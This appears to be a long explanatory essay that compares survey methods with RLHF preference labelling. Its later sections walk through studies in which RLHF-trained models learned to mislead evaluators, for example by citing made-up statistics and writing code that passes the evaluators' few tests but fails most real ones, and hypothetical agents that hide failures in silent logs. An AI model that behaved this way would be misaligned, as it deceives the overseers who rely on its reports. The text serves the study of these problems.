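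Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, which depend on content and wording and persist among people who pass attention checks. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the variation between people, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for instance by estimating how noisy each rater and item is. The researchers agree that such models exist, but argue that a single noise setting treats three different problems alike. An answer with no view behind it (a non-attitude) should be discarded, an answer that depends on context needs a better question, and a misread question needs rewriting. This seems right, but it depends on being able to tell the causes apart, and the researchers say that a non-attitude and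 a very unstable preference can look identical in the data.

Developers could also point out that their systems work well despite all this. The researchers can't answer this directly because they didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings. They acknowledge that the size of the problem in other datasets and its effect on finished systems are still unknown. They also accept that human preferences may matter less as developers turn to tasks with automatic tests, but they expect people to keep judging what is acceptable and safe.

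Repeating items adds little to the cost of labelling. In the paper's example, 10,000 labels cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

### Answering for someone else

The surveys discussed so far ask people about their own opinions. A rater looking at an incomplete log is more like a parent who tells an interviewer how often a teenage son smokes. Survey researchers call the parent's answer a proxy report. Household surveys rely on proxies because one adult can answer for everyone at home, and health researchers use them for people who are too ill to answer.

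Proxies answer some questions better than one might expect. Jeffrey Moore reviewed the research in 1988 and found little good evidence for the common assumption that people always report best about themselves. Many of the comparisons were unfair, because whoever was at home answered for those who were out, and people who are often out lead different lives. The same weakness affects a 1960s study in which Charles Cannell and colleagues compared American health interviews with hospital files. They found that people left out more hospital stays when answering for relatives than for themselves.

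The accuracy of proxies, people who answer on someone else's behalf, depends heavily on the type of question. A 1990 review by Lorene Nelson and colleagues found that relatives usually know whether someone smokes but are less reliable about how much. Mirjam Sprangers and Neil Aaronson concluded in 1992 that proxies described a patient's life more accurately when the information was concrete and observable, and that health workers tended to underestimate pain. Proxies who lived close to the patient were more accurate, although the strain of caring could bias a relative's answers.

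The most useful figures for labelling come from Thomas Achenbach and colleagues, who combined 119 studies of children's emotional and behavioural problems in 1987.

| Whose reports the studies compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people in the same role, such as both parents | 0.60 |
| People in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher | 0.28 |
| The child and someone else | 0.22 |

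Two parents agree fairly well about their child because they see the child in much the same setting. A teacher sees the child in a different setting and agrees with them less. Agreement was higher for problems that show in behaviour, such as aggression, than for internal problems such as anxiety. None of these comparisons measures accuracy, because the child's own report can also be wrong.

Raters who all read the same log are like two parents reporting on the same child. They have similar information, so their agreement is weak evidence of what someone with different information would report. A developer could have one group read the log and another try to use the computer afterwards without seeing the log. If the first group prefers agent A and the second prefers agent B, the log probably omits something important, and an expert should look at the full record.

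Proxy research also suggests that raters who don't know the answer may take hints from the form. Norbert Schwarz and Julia Bienias found in 1990 that the range of answers printed on a form influenced people's estimates of other people's habits more than estimates of their own. People had less to remember about others, so they took more hints from the form. A rater who cannot see whether an installation worked may do the same. If the options run from "minor errors" to "severe errors", she will probably conclude that errors are common. Raters could depend on such hints even more than proxies do, because proxies usually know the person well, while a crowd worker may never have seen the agent before.

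### How layout and order change the labels

Experiments confirm that the design of a labelling form affects the labels workers give. Christoph Kern and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using five versions of the task. One version put both questions on a single screen. Two put them on separate screens, one in each order, and two had workers answer one question for all their tweets before starting on the other.

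Eckman and colleagues report in their course that the share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across versions of the labelling task, and the share marking one as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%. People marked more tweets when the questions were on separate screens than when they shared one. Surveys show the same pattern, since people consider each item more carefully when they have to answer yes or no than when they tick everything that applies. Yes-or-no questions can also encourage people to say yes, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

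The researchers then trained models on the labels from each version. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with and without the feature, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Models did worse on whichever question people had answered last for the whole batch, which could be a sign of fatigue. Nobody knows the true answers for these tweets, so a higher score means the model predicted other people's labels better.

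Order matters within a question as well. Beck and colleagues (2024) found that people flagged fewer tweets as they went on, though the experiment couldn't show why. They may have got tired or become used to offensive language. A very hateful tweet can also make the next one seem mild. Likewise, a log full of crashes could make the next log look like a success if it shows no errors.

Survey researchers usually deal with order effects by showing items in a different random order to each person. This doesn't remove the effects, but it stops them from always falling on the same items. Randomising is harder in RLHF because the software draws new pairs from the policy as it learns, so pairs labelled later show more skilled behaviour. If raters who have done many batches stop reporting faults, the policy will seem to have improved even if it hasn't. Mixing some old pairs into each new batch would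 help the developer distinguish a better policy from a change in the raters.

Survey organisations often spend weeks or months testing a questionnaire before they use it. One method is cognitive interviewing, in which they ask a few people to explain how they understood each question and arrived at each answer. Eckman and colleagues recommend this for labelling too. A developer could add such interviews to the pilot described earlier, in which workers say what they think happened in an ambiguous log. A dozen interviews would be too few to estimate how common a misreading is, but they could reveal one that wouldn't be visible in thousands of consistent labels.

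Time per screen, changed answers and mouse movements are also worth saving, if raters know about the recording. These records can show that a rater never scrolled to the end of a log, but not what a rater who read the whole log assumed about the part missing from it.

### The price of a "cannot tell" button

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering "don't know" as an answer. Some think it gives people an excuse not to think, while others think that forcing an answer from someone who has none only produces bad data. Adding the option can change the results of opinion surveys a great deal, but in a labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), fewer than 3% chose it and the overall mix of labels stayed the same. In another study, people labelling text in several genres could mark a case as uncertain. The model made more mistakes in the genres where they did so more often.

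Few raters will abuse the button, then, but most won't press it when they should, because a rater who takes a silent log for a success doesn't feel unsure. Most of those who do press it have noticed that something is missing, so their answers are valuable and risky to discard.

Suppose 100 raters compare a log that hides a failure with one that reports a failure. In this invented group, 61 trust the first log and choose it, 15 notice that it hides a failure and choose the second, and 24 can't tell.

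| What the developer does with the 24 | Share choosing the silent log | Its advantage in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Makes them choose, and they split evenly | 73% | 1.0 points |
| Lets them say "cannot tell" and drops the answers | 80% | 1.4 points |
| Lets them say "cannot tell" and counts half a vote for each side | 73% | 1.0 points |

Dropping uncertain answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs that raters could not compare, makes the hidden failure look better than it would if raters had no "unsure" button. Counting each uncertain answer as half a vote for each option avoids this but is no better than forcing a choice. The button helps only if the developer checks the pairs marked "unsure" against the full record.

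If 3% of 10,000 labels come back as "cannot tell", having an expert check each one at $50 costs $15,000, more than twice the $6,700 that the labels cost. The developer can start with pairs that several raters marked "cannot tell", or sort the pairs by what the raters say was missing. If most of them wanted to know whether CUDA works, a program can check that for all those pairs, and the next version of the log can include the result.

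The button should be separate from "equally good", which is a judgement about the behaviour and belongs in the training data. It should also pay the same and take about as long as any other answer. If it is quicker, people in a hurry will use it to skip difficult logs. If it is slower or pays less, the raters who noticed the gap in the log will guess instead.

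## Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

Survey methods are mostly about getting good answers from people. A polling firm averages the answers and publishes a number, while an AI developer fits a reward model to them and trains a policy to score as highly as possible on that model. Some errors that barely affect the published number can badly damage the policy.

### Who can say that an answer is wrong

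A survey respondent knows better than anyone whether she likes the prime minister. Similarly, a rater who reads two agents' logs of a CUDA installation and says that agent A did better knows whether she likes A's log. But the developer will treat her label as evidence that CUDA works, and trying to start CUDA could show that it doesn't.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because respondents are the final authority on only part of what surveys ask. Surveys also ask about facts, and proxy reports, in which respondents answer about someone else, can be wrong. Some stated opinions are non-attitudes, given by people who have no real opinion on the question.

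Surveys and preference labels differ most in how their errors can be corrected. Suppose a survey organisation compares its answers with hospital files and finds that people leave out one stay in ten. It can divide the reported total by 0.9 and publish a good estimate without finding out who forgot. A developer who learns that raters reward a hidden fault 70% of the time can't make a similar correction, because the reward model is trained on individual labels and the developer can't tell from the 70% figure which of them are wrong.

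### One average, or a score for every case

If 60% of raters prefer short explanations and 40% prefer long ones, a survey report would give both figures. A reward model fitted to the same answers scores short explanations about 0.4 points higher, and a policy that always chooses the higher score writes short explanations every time. Similarly, if 30% of raters recognise a redirected error message, a survey table would show that minority, but the behaviour of a policy that follows the majority would not reflect it.

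The problem is even worse for rare cases. Say that in 5 of 10,000 labelled pairs, one agent deleted a backup without recording it, and the raters preferred that agent all five times. Those labels lower the raters' overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, but they may be the reward model's only evidence about deleted backups. A careful survey researcher wouldn't publish a percentage based on five people, but a reward model still outputs a score the next time an agent deletes a backup.

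Raters judge only a tiny share of what a policy does, so nearly all of a reward model's scores are extrapolations from their labels. If raters reward silent installation logs, the reward model may also score silence highly in other jobs, such as moving files or sending invoices. Survey statisticians extrapolate too, for example when they estimate opinion in a small town from similar people elsewhere. But a mistake in their estimate doesn't change the residents' opinions, whereas training can push a policy toward behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

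### Choosing the best-looking answer

In a hypothetical example, a model writes many candidate answers to a question. 98% are sound, with a true worth spread evenly between 0 and 90 points, and raters score them perfectly. The other 2% have a hidden fault that makes them worthless, but raters give them 95 points, more than any sound answer.

If a survey asked people to rate a random sample of candidates, the average rating would be 46.0 points. The true average is 44.1, and few people would worry about an error of 1.9 points.

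Now let software pick the best-looking of n candidates. A single faulty candidate is enough to win, so the chance of ending up with a fault is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

For 64 candidates, this is 73%.

| Candidates to choose from | Chance that the chosen one is faulty | Average rating of the chosen one | Its average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 46 | 44 |
| 4 | 8% | 74 | 66 |
| 16 | 28% | 88 | 61 |
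| 64 | 73% | 93 | 24 |
| 256 | 99% | 95 | 0.5 |

Selecting from a few candidates helps a lot, because it mostly finds better answers among the sound ones. The true worth of the selected answer peaks at seven candidates and then collapses, while its rating keeps rising. A developer who sees only the ratings would conclude that choosing from 256 candidates is best.

RLHF doesn't usually pick from a fixed set of candidates, but it shifts the policy in the same direction. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the starting model. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the best balance between score and penalty gives each answer x the probability

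$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward model's score. Let faulty answers score just 1 point above all the others, which is the gap that results when raters prefer them 73% of the time. Their share of the policy's answers then rises from 2% to 5% if λ is 1, to 13% if λ is 0.5 and to 53% if λ is 0.25. The fault doesn't have to look spectacular if the training pushes hard enough.

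This problem arises only when faulty answers look better to raters than sound ones. If they looked average, the best-looking of 64 answers would almost never be faulty. If raters could see the fault, selection would remove it, which is why RLHF works as well as it does on visible behaviour. Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous than a shared mistake because a shared mistake can rank the same fault first every time.

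### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The 2% and the 95 points are made up, and a real policy might never come across such a convincing fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens with real people by comparing language models before and after RLHF on two tasks for which the researchers had the right answers.

In the reading task, each question was about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two possible answers. The model picked one and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 freelancers through Upwork, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. These workers had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and choose an answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct,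 and they could run it on their own tests. The correct answers for the reading task came from several people working without a time limit, and those for the programming task came from an average of 34 tests per program.

The models trained on three kinds of reward. For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements, so they wrote a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness.

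| | Reading, rewards from similar judgements | Reading, rewards from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true correctness | Hardly any | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

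In a customer survey, the first row would have counted as progress. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the first kind of reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, more often than if they had guessed at random. Lang and colleagues call this experiment the work most closely related to their own, and it fits their definition of deceptive inflation.

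Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators got worse (71% and 76% in the two reading versions, 90% in programming), though with ten programmers the programming result is only just significant (p = 0.049).

After training, the models' wrong answers were better suited to how evaluators checked them. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but afterwards the evidence was relevant and the arguments were no longer self-contradictory. In one case, made-up statistics persuaded an evaluator to agree. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem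 passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, correctness went up and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behaviour, not the extra training itself.

They also tried to catch wrong answers with a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on faults that had developed during RLHF. A similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A detector that works on planted faults may therefore miss faults that develop unintentionally.

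This evidence bears only indirectly on crowd labels. The evaluators were more skilled than typical crowd workers, and they earned $3 for each correct verdict in the reading task and up to $9 in programming. They judged single answers as right or wrong instead of giving preference labels. They had all the information they needed and mainly lacked time, so a longer deadline might have helped them, but it can't help someone with an incomplete log. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters.

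### Did the training give the truth a chance?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious criticism after they set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The models received the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

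The model in training also saw little of the passage, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages in the training set, and it judged that 88.6% no longer contained enough to answer the question. A model without that information can still guess and write a persuasive argument for its guess. When they re-ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

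They then fixed the set-up for the version with Chatbot Arena rewards. Both models received the whole passage, which required a newer language model that could take in longer texts. The policy also had to reason before it answered, and the reward model got new instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. The lower starting point may include answers that the model failed to finish.)

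To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the full passage clearly accounts for much of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the score rises while accuracy falls, did not return even with the text missing. This test therefore doesn't support their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, but the researchers did not have the computing time to find out which.

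Chandna and colleagues recruited no human evaluators, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the corrected model's wrong answers. The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

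The critics' post on the dispute includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because it was supposed to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that nothing in the training asked the models to deceive anybody. The critics respond that the original paper doesn't mention the missing passages or the cuts, and that an earlier study gave judges who couldn't read the passage other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

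The original reading result now looks like a weak guide to how a well-resourced laboratory's chatbot will turn out. It is more relevant to raters who can't see what happened, because a judge without the passage is in much the same position as a rater without the discarded error message. The correction is also relevant, since accuracy improved a great deal once the judge and the policy had the facts.

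Neither side tested the combination that matters most for agents, in which the policy has the full passage and the judge does not. In the original set-up neither had it, and in the corrected one both did. An agent that has just failed to install CUDA can see the error message, but the rater can't. Unlike the reading model, which had to guess, the agent could report the failure, but a rater who trusts logs that don't mention a failure would still give it a reason not to. An experiment could test this by giving the policy the whole passage, withholding it from the judge, and having people evaluate the answers.

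The two sides disagree less about the general risk. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products that companies optimised for user feedback.

### Raters who know they are teaching

Survey respondents sometimes answer in a way meant to influence the resulting decision. If the council asks whether people would use a new bus route, someone who wants the route may say she would take it every day when she expects to take it once a month. Raters who know that their answers train an AI system could also exaggerate their preferences to influence how it behaves.

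Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The researchers analysed the choices of 213 people from Prolific, who each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Half the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

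Those participants rejected more of the offers from $1 to $3 than the others did (p = 0.01), while the two groups treated offers from $4 to $6 alike (p = 0.58). The first group gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, but the amounts were small. The bonus was 5% of the result of one randomly drawn round, so rejecting $3 cost a participant 15 cents if that round was drawn and 0.6 cents on average. People might be less willing to reject unfair offers if it cost them a day's wages.

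The participants could have been training the AI to make them better offers in the later session, particularly as that session had a 15% bonus. But a second experiment found the same behaviour in people who would never meet the AI they trained. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, results were also very similar when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet it.

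*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) confirmed the pattern in a larger set of five experiments and found that it outlasted the training. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024) reports that the participants returned after two or three days and played as they had before, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. A crowd worker might likewise carry a habit from one client's task into the next. Survey researchers have a related worry that answering the same questionnaire every few months may change the people on a panel.

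Survey respondents who exaggerate about a bus route want something for themselves. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested whether people who train AI do too. Some participants trained an AI that would later receive proposals, either from them or from others. A selfish participant who expected to make the proposals should accept every unfair offer, because she would collect the money now and teach the AI to accept unfair offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers instead. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. They may be right, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would make the same choices.

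Treiman warns in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that other people may not share her participants' interest in fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

It isn't obvious which behaviour a developer should record. A system that predicts how people will act needs to learn from their ordinary choices, whereas a system that makes offers should perhaps learn from what people would like a machine to do. Either way, the pilot and the real task should give workers the same explanation of how their answers will be used. If the pilot looks like a survey and the real task mentions training an AI, answers in the pilot may not predict the labels in the real task.

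Each participant in these games saw the whole offer. When a log is incomplete, the wish to teach could do good or harm. Take a rater in the CUDA example who dislikes concealment by 1 point and thinks there is a 25% chance that a silent log hides a failure. She values the silent log at −0.5 and an honest failure at −4, so she would choose the honest log more often than not only if she thought teaching honesty was worth more than 3.5 points. In that case, her labels will discourage agents from hiding errors, but they will also penalise an agent that sensibly stopped after the drivers, because its log looks the same as one that hides a failure.

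### Ratings that people already game

Many surveys also change what they measure, because someone's income depends on the result. A teacher whose promotion depends on student ratings can mark generously just before the questionnaire goes out. A hospital can spend more on quiet rooms and friendly receptionists, which patients notice, and less on infection control, which they mostly don't. An online seller can offer a voucher in return for a five-star review. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once people or systems aim at it, which Wen and colleagues also use to explain their results.

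The selection arithmetic also applies to seller ratings. If 2% of sellers buy enough fake reviews to come out on top, and a shop promotes the highest-rated of 64 sellers, the promoted seller is a cheat 73% of the time. Surveys can be used either to average ratings or to select by them, and these are different activities. A developer can therefore learn from people who run rating systems that others try to cheat, and would be wrong to learn only from pollsters.

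A trained policy is still a harder case than a teacher, for two reasons. It can try far more variations than a teacher could in a whole career, and training reinforces whatever scores well, even if the policy first did it by accident. The policy also lacks the restraints a teacher has from colleagues, a reputation and usually a conscience.

The other difference is that crowd workers don't live with the consequences of the behaviour they label. A buyer whose kettle breaks in the second month can write a new review, and a patient who catches an infection will probably mention it. The shoppers in *RLHS* lowered their ratings once they learned that their purchase lacked the feature they needed. A crowd worker who prefers a silent log never has to use the computer, so she doesn't experience anything that would change her next label.

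Developers can run a version of the new review by drawing pairs from the current policy and collecting fresh labels, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. Suppose a reward model has learned from early examples that shorter logs are better, and the policy starts to produce empty ones. The model predicts that raters will prefer the new logs to the old ones 85% of the time, but raters shown 200 fresh pairs prefer the new logs only 60% of the time. The gap is about seven times its standard error, so the developer can be confident that the reward model no longer predicts raters' preferences accurately. Adding the fresh labels to the training data should correct the model.

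If the policy has learned to redirect error messages instead, new labels will still agree with the reward model, because the raters can't see the fault. In the example with 64 candidates, raters would give the chosen answers an average of 93 points no matter how many times the developer asked them.

Between these cases are faults that some raters notice. Let d be the share of raters who recognise the fault and always reject it, while the rest prefer the faulty log 73% of the time. Fresh labels turn against the fault only when

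$$0.73\,(1 - d) < 0.5$$

which requires d to be above about 32%. If 40% of raters recognise the fault, the next round of training will discourage it. If 20% do, the faulty log still wins 58% of the comparisons, and each new round of labels gives the policy another reason to keep it.

d can also fall during training. With Chatbot Arena rewards, Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected or doubted 53.3% of the wrong answers before training and 29.8% afterwards. The 32% threshold doesn't apply directly to these figures because the evaluators were judging single answers, but a drop of that size would be enough to take d from above the threshold to below it. A developer who measured how well raters spot faults at the start of training shouldn't assume they still do as well at the end.

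So fresh labels are a good defence against faults that enough raters can see, or whose consequences reach the raters before the next round. To catch other faults, some of the fresh checks have to use the full record. Selection makes those checks more efficient, because a fault that helps an answer get chosen becomes common among the chosen answers. An expert who reads the full records of 100 random candidates from the untrained model in the example has a 13% chance of finding no faulty ones. If the expert instead reads the records of five answers, each chosen from 64 candidates, at a total cost of $250 ($50 a record), the chance of finding at least one faulty answer is 99.8%.
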